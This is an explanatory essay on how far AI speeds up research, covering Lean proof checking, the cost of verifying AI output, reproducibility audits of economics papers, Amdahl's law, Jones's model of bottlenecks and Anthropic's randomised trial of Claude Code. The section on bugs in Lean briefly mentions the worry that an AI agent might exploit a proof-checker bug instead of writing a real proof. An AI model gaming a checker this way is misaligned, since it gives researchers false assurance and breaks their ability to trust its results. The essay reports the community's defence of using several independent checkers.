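A person has to judge whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Suppose someone means to state that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally adds a condition that no number meets. Lean will accept a very short proof, because a claim about no numbers is automatically true. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula can look right to a mathematician but mean something else.

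This was not a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the remaining checks, in which dozens of people compiled the code and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.

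This comparison matters because code that Lean accepts may prove something other than the result a paper announces. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard says that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only the words "with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

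Bugs in Lean are a smaller but real worry. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that a short spike of bugs turned up in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do so unless somebody asked it to. To guard against this, the community ran the Riemann proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

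Lean's record among the October papers is good so far. Three of them were retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But a Lean proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. An economist can use Lean to prove a theorem about a market when its assumptions hold in no real market. A Lean check also doesn't explain why a result holds. Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

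### Checking cost

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so people have to check AI outputs themselves. The time and money this takes is the *checking cost*.

Suppose a task takes a researcher 10 hours by hand. With AI, producing the output takes 2 hours and checking it takes 3. One time in five the output is unusable, and the researcher has to do the task by hand after all. The average time is 2 + 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 hours, so the speedup is 10/7, or about 1.4, compared with 5 if checking and failures are ignored.

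In general, if a task takes T hours by hand, a hours with AI and c hours to check, and a fraction q of the outputs fail, the speedup is T / (a + c + qT). Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| | Average hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 7 | 1.4 |
| AI does its part instantly | 5 | 2 |
| Checking takes half an hour | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Half of the outputs fail | 10 | 1 |
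| A machine checks for free, and the AI retries until it passes | 2.5 | 4 |

Making the AI infinitely fast helps less than making the check quicker. The last row gains the most because a failed attempt takes 2 hours instead of 10. That row is calculated with the same 80% chance of success for each new attempt, but a model is more likely than average to fail at a task it has already failed once.

A researcher who skips the check gets back to a speedup of 5, but a fifth of the results are wrong. This is not a task speedup as defined earlier, which requires equal quality.

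### Software and theory

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues) collects eight projects in which researchers used coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software, mostly for biology. The project that was easiest to check needed the least human help. Its goal was to speed up HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing, without changing its output, so the agent could compare the old and new output files byte by byte. The agent cut the running time by 31% with essentially no human intervention after the first prompt.

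In the other seven projects, people spent much of their effort deciding how to check the work and then checking it. One team had an agent rewrite STAR, a program that matches fragments of RNA to a genome. To get beyond 90% agreement with the original, the team had to trace individual fragments through both programs and find where they diverged. The final version agreed with STAR on more than 99.8% of a small set of yeast data. In another project, agents added new methods to a statistics package called bayesm. The results looked plausible but were wrong, and the team found this out only by running further tests, including some on simulated data where the right answer was known.

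The check can also be wrong. In a project to insert artificial mutations into DNA data, an audit reported a fault that did not exist, and the agent changed the program to fix it. Li and colleagues found that agents were unreliable at judging whether they had finished, and that the last part of a project often took the most work.

The largest gain came from RustQC, which replaces 15 tools for checking the quality of RNA data. On one large dataset, it cut the total running time from 15 hours 34 minutes to 14 minutes 54 seconds, a factor of more than 60. That is computer time; the projects did not systematically measure how much time researchers saved. The longer time is the total if the 15 tools run one after another, so a laboratory that runs them in parallel would save less waiting time. The teams reported their own results, and Li and two other contributors work at OpenAI.

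Woodruff and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in theoretical research, mostly in computer science. Researchers split unsolved problems into small lemmas, gave Gemini the outline of a proof, and pointed out Gemini's mistakes, such as a wrong constant. In one case, Gemini connected a conjecture about networks of shortest total length to a theorem from a distant part of geometry, which settled the conjecture.

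Where possible, a computer did some of the checking. To find an exact formula for the spectrum of cosmic strings (hypothetical defects in space), Gemini proposed a solution, wrote code to test it numerically, and used the error messages to correct itself or abandon the approach. A close numerical match is good evidence for a formula, but not a proof. Human experts had to read the arguments for most of the other results. These cases all went well, so they don't show how long people spent checking proofs that failed.

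### Rerunning 4,452 economics papers

Data analysis is harder to check than a proof, because code can run without errors and still give the wrong answer. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) cites a benchmark of statistical tasks in economics. AI agents got 79% of the results right at first, and 97% once they could run their code and correct it. In all the remaining failures, the code ran without an error message but returned wrong numbers. This can happen when a program joins two tables using an ID number that several households share, and so gives some households the wrong income.

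People make these mistakes too. Singh and colleagues also cite an audit that found substantive coding errors in 26 of 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. Other researchers could reproduce the results of 85% of the articles from the original data and code, but this check can miss coding errors because rerunning the code repeats them.

Many economics journals require a replication package, which contains the data and code behind an article. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to check 4,452 of these packages from five top journals, a task that people could hardly attempt by hand. The model flagged discrepancies with the published results in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

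A flag may concern a single number in an appendix, and many packages have parts missing, so the 78% of articles that were flagged are not necessarily wrong. In *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), a similar AI workflow fully reproduced 87% of 92 studies, and it failed on the rest because the published materials were incomplete.

Flags can also be false alarms. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had an agent search 20 cancer papers for debatable choices that could change the conclusions. It flagged 55 of the 579 findings it had fully reproduced. Experts reviewed ten of these flags and rejected nine; the tenth needed further review. Debatable choices are subtler than mismatched numbers, so this rate of false alarms may not carry over to economics. Someone still has to check the flags, though. If an expert needed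 two hours for each of the 3,460 flagged economics articles, that would take nearly 7,000 hours, or three to four years of full-time work.

The workflow also tested how much results depended on single observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit, such as a person or a firm, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. However, an estimate close to zero can easily double or change sign without affecting the article's conclusion.

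The faster code may be the most immediately useful result. In 496 articles, the model made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy, sometimes by applying standard programming techniques and sometimes by replacing the method with a better algorithm or an exact formula. These improvements are easy to check because the new results can be compared with the old code's. The model also proposed extensions to the analysis in 923 articles, which are much harder to judge because there is no earlier answer to compare with and somebody has to decide whether the extension was worth doing.

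### When AI can do the checking

Checking would cost far less if people could leave it to another AI system. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many known errors AI checkers find in papers that evaluate government policies. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About 18 months later, in July 2026, one model found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

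The 99% figure comes from papers with one error each. Checkers find a smaller share of the errors when a paper has several, as AI-written papers often do. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an AI checker read 1,000 papers generated by their own project. It found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842, according to an article in The Economist quoted by Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. Checkers therefore perform below their best score on the papers that most need checking.

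A more basic difficulty is that the author and the checker may make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI author gets 20% of its results wrong, and a checker catches 90% of errors. If the checker is equally likely to catch every kind of error, only 2% of all results are wrong and go unnoticed. Two more independent checks would reduce this to 0.02%. Now suppose that half of the author's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, so it never catches them. One check leaves 11% of the results wrong and unnoticed, and three checks still leave about 10%. A researcher whose result passes all three checks may therefore become more confident with little reason.

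*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes two AI runs in economic theory that started from different versions of a problem and arrived at the same central mathematical object without seeing each other's output. The paper does not count the runs as fully independent because both used Claude Opus 4.8 and shared whatever biases that model has, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would otherwise be. The same problem can arise with Lean when one model writes both the formal statement and the proof, because a model that misunderstands the question can write a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

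The best evidence for AI checking comes from cases where the checker was very different from the author. Woodruff and colleagues describe how Gemini found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. The preprint's definition required a property to hold perfectly, but its construction achieved it only statistically, and human readers had at first missed the difference. An ordinary request for a review tended to give shallow results, so the researchers told Gemini to write a review, criticise its own findings and then revise them. Torres reports that on the day Alpöge released his proof, a mathematician posted a colleague's 940-page human-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

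It also helps if the checker can't see the original code or results. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents only the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, so the agents couldn't copy coding errors. According to The Economist, when the agents' numbers differed from the published ones, the AI and the original researchers were at fault about equally often, with the researchers more often at fault as the models improved. An unclear description of the methods could still mislead the agents.

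AI is less reliable at finding flaws when nobody knows where to look. The Economist also describes an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University on papers in economic theory. AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw, but it did not yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to find one.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that AI checkers' confidence scores are too inaccurate to show which papers a person can safely skip. A laboratory can still have people check a random sample of the outputs the AI approved to estimate how many errors get through. If they check 60 outputs and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. At 3 hours per output, this takes 180 hours, which is well worth it for thousands of similar outputs but not for ten.

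## How bottlenecks limit the total gain

Easier checking speeds up one part of a project. How much sooner the whole project finishes depends on the parts that stay slow. For a fixed list of tasks, we can calculate the gain with a short formula from computer engineering.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl considered how much faster a program could run on many processors. Extra processors don't help with steps that have to happen one after another. If those steps take a tenth of the running time on one processor, the program can never run more than ten times faster, however many processors it has.

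The same reasoning applies to a research project. Suppose one takes 100 days without AI:

| Stage | Days without AI | Task speedup | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Hypotheses | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Experiments | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Analysis | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Writing | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 100 | | 57 |

The project speedup is 100/57, or about 1.75, although the average speedup of the five stages is 3. In general, if each stage takes a fraction f of the original time and AI makes it k times faster, the project speedup is 1 divided by the sum of f/k over all stages.

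If every stage except the experiments took no time, the project would still take 40 days, a speedup of 2.5. It would take slightly less time, 37 days, if the experiments ran twice as fast and the other stages stayed as they are in the table, a speedup of 2.7. But doubling the speed of experiments is hard when cells need time to grow and patients need time to recover.

The slow stage also takes up a larger share of the project's time as the other stages speed up. Experiments took 40% of the time in the original project and take 70% in the new one, so speeding up the other stages further can make the new project at most 1.43 times faster.

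The total gain therefore depends heavily on where researchers use AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. In the project above, those two stages take 25 days. If AI made them instantaneous and helped with nothing else, the project speedup would be 1.33.

Amdahl's law assumes that the laboratory does the same amount of each task as before. It could instead keep spending 15 days on reading, 25 on analysis and so on, and get more done in each stage. The resulting work would have taken 275 days by hand, a gain of 2.75. The 1.75 corresponds to METR's uplift on old tasks and the 2.75 to its uplift on new tasks, and the gain in value usually lies between the two. A laboratory that has no use for five times as much analysis will gain close to 1.75.

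### Jones's model

Amdahl's law leaves out money. In Jones's model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. The machines include AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. The laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would.

The gain from AI depends mainly on three numbers. The *automation share* is the fraction of research tasks that machines perform. *Machine productivity* is how much machines get done on those tasks. The *complementarity parameter*, theta, measures how much weak performance on one task holds back the research as a whole.

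Theta determines what kind of average combines the tasks. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one to a million. If theta is 1, the project's output is the ordinary average, about 500,000. If theta is 0, it is the geometric mean, 1,000. If theta is −1, it is the harmonic mean, just under 2. As theta approaches minus infinity, the project's output approaches 1, the output of the weaker task. Jones assumes that theta is below zero in research. Amdahl's law is the case where theta is −1, because it takes a harmonic mean of the stages' speeds.

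At theta = −1, Jones's formula for the gain is:

gain = 1 / [ r(1 − s) + (s/√λ) × (1 − r(1 − g))/g ]²

Here s is the share of spending that goes to machines before the change, and g is the share of tasks they do. Afterwards, machines are λ times as productive, and people still do a fraction r of the tasks they used to do. The first term in the square brackets represents the work that people keep. The second term represents the work that machines do, and it shrinks towards zero as machines improve.

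In Jones's main example, machines start with a third of the spending and half of the tasks. The third comes from US and OECD statistics, in which wages make up about two-thirds of research spending. The half is only an illustration. The formula then gives these gains:

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than before | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
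| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

The last column gives the cap on the gain in each case. Infinitely good machines that take on no new tasks would make progress only 2.25 times faster. If they also took over 25% of the tasks people do now, the cap would be 4, and with 90% it would be 225. Machines that took over the same 90% but were only ten times better than today's would make progress 14 times faster.

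Jones concludes that automating more tasks matters more than doing a few of them extremely well. In this example, progress can't become ten times faster until machines take over about half of the tasks people do now, however good the machines are. A tenfold gain requires machines about 100 times better than today's if they take over 60% of those tasks, but only about ten times better if they take over 80%.

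The cap of 2.25 also overstates what AI alone could do, because it assumes that telescopes and centrifuges become infinitely good as well. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the other machines stay as they are, the cap falls to 1.44. Jones points out that even this gain would matter over time. Raising productivity growth by a factor of 1.44, from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, would make people about 50 times richer after 150 years, instead of about 15 times richer.

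These are all initial gains. For outcomes that grow exponentially, such as the power of computer chips, Jones expects the gain to fade as further improvements become harder to find.

### Moving people to the work that remains

Amdahl's law caps the gain at one divided by the share of the work that remains, which gives 1.5, 2 and 15. The caps of 2.25, 4 and 225 are the squares of these numbers because they also include the gain from moving money and people.

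Suppose ten researchers work on ten equally important tasks, one person to each, and theta is −1. AI then takes over six of the tasks and does unlimited amounts of them for free. If the six people it replaces have nothing else to do, progress becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times faster, as under Amdahl's law. If they instead join the other four, each remaining task has 2.5 people instead of one, and 2.5 times as much of each gets done. Overall progress is then 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times faster on the same budget.

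A single project still can't finish sooner than Amdahl's law allows. If the cells need 40 days to grow, adding more people won't shorten that time. The laboratory makes extra progress by running more experiments in parallel and planning each one better. The 6.25 is therefore a gain in progress per dollar, and the maximum speedup for a single project is still 2.5.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratory can make good use of unlimited reading and analysis. If every project needs exactly one review of the literature and one analysis, a second review is worthless. Theta is then minus infinity, and the only gain left is the 2.5 from moving people.

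Another assumption, which Jones makes for simplicity, is that people are equally good at every task. His work on the burden of knowledge suggests that this is too optimistic, because specialists who have trained for years can't easily switch. If the six who move are half as productive as the four who were already there, the gain falls from 6.25 to about 4.4. If the remaining tasks all depend on one fully booked telescope, moving people gains nothing.

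### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (November 5, 2026) estimates such gains for particular fields. It draws on 207,049 Claude research sessions, a survey of 528 scientists, and a model like Jones's. Jones is one of the three lead authors, so the study is not an independent test of his approach.

The sessions show where scientists use AI now. A language model sorted them into 7,262 research tasks across 34 fields, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026). On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the model chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, so results for broad categories are more reliable than those for single tasks.

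Analysing data takes an estimated 27.6% of research time but accounts for 48.1% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Gathering data takes 28.6% of the time but accounts for only 11.9% of sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) adds that the surveyed scientists ranked generating ideas and gathering data as the two most important activities for their results. Scientists use AI relatively little for the work they consider most important.

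For the scenarios, the survey supplied estimates of how much of each kind of work AI can take over, on a scale from none to all. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), gives the resulting gains in research output:

| Field | Today's AI, used by everyone | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | 15 to 16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 3 to 4 |
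| Art | 1.35 | 15 to 16 |

The first column assumes that a whole field already uses AI for everything it can do. Actual gains so far are smaller. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), for instance, researchers given a coding agent started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers after six months.

Art and chemistry have similar values in the first column but very different ones in the second. AI is weak at interpreting art today, but hardly any of that work is physical, so little limits the gain once AI improves. In chemistry, biomedicine and materials science, 38 to 41% of research hours go to physical work, and people still do all of it in the second scenario.

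Most of the other numbers follow from the prices of human and AI work. The study assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour, an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one human hour, so AI does an hour of human work for $6. According to 新智元, today's AI could take over 27 to 52% of researchers' hours. At 52%, the average hour of work costs 0.48 × $95 + 0.52 × $6 = $48.70, so the same budget buys 1.95 times as much research. At 27%, it buys 1.34 times as much. These gains are close to the highest and lowest in the first column.

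When AI does all the work, the gain is $95/$6, or about 16. This maximum depends on the price of AI, and halving that price would double it.

The gain in the laboratory sciences depends heavily on theta. If 40% of the work is physical and every project keeps the same mix of tasks, the budget buys only 2.3 times as many projects. At theta = −1, Jones's formula gives 3.3, within the study's range of 3 to 4. To reach the larger gain, laboratories must get more out of each experiment by using plenty of cheap planning and analysis. The earlier gain of 6.25 also left 40% of the work to people, but it assumed that AI cost nothing. At $6 per replaced hour, that gain falls to the same 3.3.

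The cap of 16 is even more sensitive to checking. If a researcher had to spend 12 minutes checking each hour's worth of AI work, that would add $19 to the $6 cost, and the cap would fall to 3.8. Gains of 15 to 16 are possible only if people can rely on AI output with almost no checking. Lean makes that nearly possible for some proofs, but statistics and art have no comparable tool.

The study presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. EconoTimes notes that the surveyed scientists were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, who may be more optimistic about AI than their colleagues and have less experience with computer science or art.

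The scenarios also leave out teaching, reviewing and other non-research work, which Park puts at 63.4% of researchers' time. If AI did a third of this work, and universities let researchers spend the freed hours on research, research time would rise by 58%. That is more than chemistry would gain from making full use of today's AI in research itself.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Jones opens his paper with a quotation from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. Amodei proposed similarly asking how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high.

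In Jones's model, the return to a small improvement in machines equals their share of research spending. If machines account for a third of that spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by about a third of a percent. The return falls as machines improve. In the example above, the first doubling of machine productivity speeds up progress by 23%, but going from 100 to 200 times today's productivity speeds it up by only 3%.

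Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Jones's example, even these systems would not make progress ten times faster if more than half of researchers' work had to happen outside a computer. If AI could also do most of that other work, a tenfold gain could easily follow. The two views are partly compatible, since Amodei accepted that the physical world and human institutions would cause delays that no amount of intelligence could remove.

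### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that people will remain a bottleneck even in purely mental work, because they have to tell AI what they want.

Liang treats a task as a series of decisions. An AI agent can guess many of them from what it already knows, such as how to lay out a standard report. A person has to make the rest, which Liang calls novel. People also have to check the output, correct mistakes and divide up the work. If each of these jobs takes roughly constant effort per decision, a project twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Better AI lowers the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the size of the project. In Liang's simulations, when 30% of decisions are novel, more capable AI cuts human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. Liang acknowledges that the simulation results follow directly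 from the assumptions, so they illustrate the argument without adding evidence for it.

The paper's section on teams shows how much gains in speed and output can differ. In one example, the best team for a large project without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With AI agents that make each person ten times as productive, the best team has 18 people and takes 55 units. A larger team would be slower because everyone's extra output has to fit together with everyone else's. The project finishes only 1.8 times as fast, but it uses a tenth as much human time, so the original 100 people could work on five or six such projects at once and finish about ten times as many per year. The example uses invented figures for the tenfold productivity gain and for how much coordination slows a team.

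Liang also uses Amdahl's law to explain Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% is a chain of insights that each depend on the last, the speedup is at most tenfold, and a century of progress would take ten years even if the routine work took no time. Liang considers a tenfold speedup of the routine work plausible, but that would make the whole project only 5.3 times faster, so a century of progress would take 19 years. The 90% figure is an assumption. To fit a century of progress into five years, the chain of insights could make up no more than 5% of the work.

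In March 2026, Liang expected AI to be very good at exploiting what people already know but mediocre at the frontier, which would leave finding new ideas to people. Results in mathematics since then count against that part of the argument. For instance, the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a completely new construction.

Liang did allow for something like this: when somebody can state a goal completely and a computer can check the result, the human effort no longer grows with the size of the task. An open conjecture written in Lean fits this description. Most goals can't be stated completely in advance, because people discover what they want only when they see a proposal. A doctor who asks for a drug to treat Raynaud's disease may not think to mention price until AI suggests one that no patient could afford. Expressing each such preference takes human time, and this part of Liang's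 argument doesn't depend on AI being uncreative.

Liang thinks AI that learns during a task is the most likely thing to prove the argument wrong. An agent that needed less and less guidance as a project went on could do a much larger project with only a little more human help.

### New methods can skip the slow task

The arguments of Amdahl, Jones and Liang share three premises: research consists of tasks, the tasks are complements (so a shortage of one limits the value of the others), and AI can't do some of them. If all three hold, the tasks AI can't do limit the total gain.

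The first premise is fine as a description of a finished project, but future projects may not involve the same tasks. AlphaFold, for example, can spare a biologist the work of measuring a protein's shape by predicting it. It would be misleading to count that measurement as a task AI can't do just because AI can't operate the X-ray equipment.

Tasks also affect one another. In the 100-day project, the experiments have a task speedup of 1. But if better hypotheses halve the number of experiments the laboratory must run in sequence, the experiments take 20 days and the project takes 37.

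New tools can create tasks for people as well as take them over. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's comment that computers vastly improved some important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important work. AI creates the task of checking its output, and ten days of checking would lengthen the project in the table from 57 days to 67 and reduce its speedup from 1.75 to 1.49.

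A cap based on today's list of tasks therefore applies only to research as it is now done. It is most useful for the next few years, before laboratories have time to reorganise.

### How strongly tasks depend on one another

Everything in Jones's model is very sensitive to theta. With machines starting at a third of the spending, the caps for infinitely good machines are:

| Theta | No new tasks | 25% of human tasks | 90% of human tasks |
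|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 |
| −1 | 2.25 | 4 | 225 |
| −2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 58 |
| Minus infinity | 1.5 | 2 | 15 |

The main evidence for a value near −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated theta for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1.

But they estimated theta from how human teams' results vary with the people on them. This measures how far a weak colleague holds back a strong one, and the same number may not describe how far slow experiments hold back very cheap analysis. Colleagues also differ from one another far less than AI may come to differ from people. A value of theta that fits when one person is three times as productive as another may be too high or too low when a machine is 10,000 times as productive. Jones suggests measuring theta directly, by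 varying how well people or AI perform single tasks within a project and observing how the result changes.

Jones also argues from history. His computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime to invert by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes vastly improve on the eye, but other tasks still limit astronomy and biology. These examples are good evidence that improving a single task has diminishing returns. They provide little evidence about what happens when many tasks improve at once, as they might with AI, because earlier tools weren't designed to replace most of a researcher's work.

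A simpler test is to ask what happens when one task goes completely wrong. If a contaminated culture or a coding error can ruin a whole study, theta can't be above zero. That rules out averaging the task speedups, but theta could still be −0.5 or −2. With 90% of human tasks automated, the cap is 3,375 if theta is −0.5 and 58 if it is −2.

### Choosing questions that suit AI

The tasks within a project may be strong complements even when the field as a whole is more flexible, because researchers can switch to different projects. Suppose AI makes computational projects ten times faster and experimental ones 1.2 times faster, and a scientist used to split her time equally between them. She finishes projects 2.1 times as fast if she keeps the same mix, and ten times as fast if she does only computational ones.

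The switch makes sense if a computational project is worth more than 12% as much as an experimental one (1.2/10). This threshold is low, so many scientists would probably switch. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes making such a switch. He stopped pushing Claude towards problems it found hard and let it look for ones that suited it. This led to a toolkit for exact calculations with uses in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first, many of the connections Claude found were correct but scientifically unremarkable, and Schwartz needed experts in those fields to direct it towards questions they cared about.

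How far this can go depends on how many important questions need no new measurements. *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, from the Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering, is an attempt to list them. It covers problems whose answers are implicit in existing data and theory, and problems whose solutions a computer can search for using a model scientists trust. It leaves out problems that need new experiments, which may be slow or expensive. The institute hypothesizes that a meaningful fraction of important unsolved problems belong on the list, but nobody yet knows how large that fraction is.

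Switching questions raises researchers' output more reliably than it helps people waiting for a particular answer. A patient with lung scarring gains little when biologists switch to population genetics. Jones describes a second layer of bottlenecks that arises because people die of many diseases. If only the diseases that suit AI were cured, the rest would still limit life expectancy, just as the slowest tasks limit a project.

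### The share that AI can't do is shrinking

The third premise is true today, since AI can't do a chemist's bench work without a robot, and robots can do only some of it. But "AI can't do this" may mean that the task is impossible, that using AI for it costs too much, that nobody trusts the result or that the rules forbid it. Falling prices can make using AI affordable and better checking can make its results trusted, but changing the rules depends on governments and ethics boards.

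According to 新智元, 38% of the scientists in Anthropic's survey think AI already matches top researchers at analysing data, and 94% expect it to by 2030. Only 40% expect AI to be able to complete a whole project alone before 2030, while 64% expect this by 2035. These scientists therefore expect people to remain part of most projects for some years after AI matches top researchers at analysis, which is consistent with bottlenecks limiting the total gain.

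The cap becomes much harder to predict as the share of tasks that people still do shrinks. At theta = −1, with free AI and people who can move between tasks, the cap is one divided by the square of that share. If the share is 40%, the cap is 6.25, and if it is 35%, the cap is 8.2, so a forecast of the share that is off by five percentage points still gives roughly the right cap. The same error between 10% and 5% changes the cap from 100 to 400.

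## What studies of working researchers have measured

The caps in the last section depend on assumptions about which tasks AI can take over and how strongly tasks hold one another back. Finding out how much AI helps researchers now requires observing or surveying them. The results so far range from no detectable increase in finished papers to ten times as much output. Much of that range comes from differences in what the studies measured and how.

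### Which evidence to trust most

Measuring a speedup means comparing what researchers did with AI to what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the second, so a study has to estimate it, and some methods are much better than others.

A randomised trial is the best way to test whether an AI tool helps researchers. It offers the tool to people chosen at random, so the groups with and without the offer are alike on average beforehand, even in traits that are hard to record, such as ambition. If one group later does better by more than chance can explain, the offer of the tool is the likely cause. But a trial covers particular people using a particular tool for a limited time, and the tool may be out of date by the time the results appear.

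Usage records show what people did, without relying on their memories. For instance, the 207,000 research sessions that Anthropic analysed show which tasks scientists bring to Claude, but not how long those tasks would have taken without it. Records are more informative when some people start using AI earlier than others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million records of software work to compare how work changed at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding became more productive, but only part of the gain reached the finished software. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck, because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. This is weaker evidence than assigning AI by lottery would give, because firms choose when to adopt AI, and some may do so just as they improve in other ways.

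Surveys can cover many fields quickly, but respondents have to estimate their own speedup by imagining how long their work would have taken without AI. Testimony from a single scientist has the same problem, and people with dramatic results are also more likely to write about them. Such testimony can still show that a large gain is possible, such as finishing a project in a tenth of the usual time, but not that it is common.

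### Anthropic's trial of a coding agent

The best evidence on researchers is the trial that Anthropic published on December 7, 2026. It began in March with 1,208 quantitative social scientists at universities in the United States and Canada. The team separately followed the 248 who already used coding agents. A lottery gave 400 of the other 960 two months of free access to Claude Code, and the remaining 560 served as the control group.

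*클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, gives more detail. The lottery assigned whole departments, which made people in the control group less likely to learn the tool from a colleague. The team registered its outcomes and statistical models in advance, so it could not later choose whichever gave the best results. After six months, 82% of the group with access and 79% of the control group answered the final survey.

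The group with access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. It also produced 3.5% more papers, counting working papers, journal submissions and resubmissions, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −6.4% to +14.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the quality of the papers and scored those from the group with access 0.02 standard deviations higher, a difference that is also indistinguishable from zero.

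The trial doesn't establish that AI helps people start projects but not finish them. The confidence interval for the change in papers includes a small decrease and, just barely, a 14% increase, which would match the increase in projects.

The trial also measured the effect of offering people Claude Code, which is smaller than the effect of using it. After six months, 46% of the group with access used a coding agent regularly, but so did 27% of the control group. MIT's recruitment notice said that half of the participants would be offered Claude Code, so the trial probably attracted people who wanted it, and some of those not offered it bought it themselves. The offer therefore produced only 19 extra regular users per 100 people. If each of them wrote 20% more papers because of the tool and nobody else gained, the whole group's average would rise by 3.8%, about what the team found.

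The same arithmetic doesn't work well for projects, because each extra regular user would have to start about 74% more of them to raise the group's average by 14%. More likely, many others tried the tool during the two free months and started something with it. Some participants may also have counted projects more generously, because they reported their own numbers and knew which group they were in. People might disagree, for example, about whether an idea that Claude Code turned into a few graphs in an afternoon counts as a project.

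The participants' other answers suggest why papers might lag behind. People with access were more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and checking whether results held up under different assumptions (39% against 28%). They were hardly more likely to use it for ideas or research design. But in 송's list of what held back researchers who did not use coding agents, getting data came first (56%), followed by writing (49%), and only 34% named cleaning data and coding. Of the people with access, 55% said coding had become faster or easier, but only 6% said they had more time to think or write.

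This is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts. The law also fits the finding that access raised the output of papers by 23.6% among people who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial. However, the team had not planned this comparison in advance, and anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group with a large effect.

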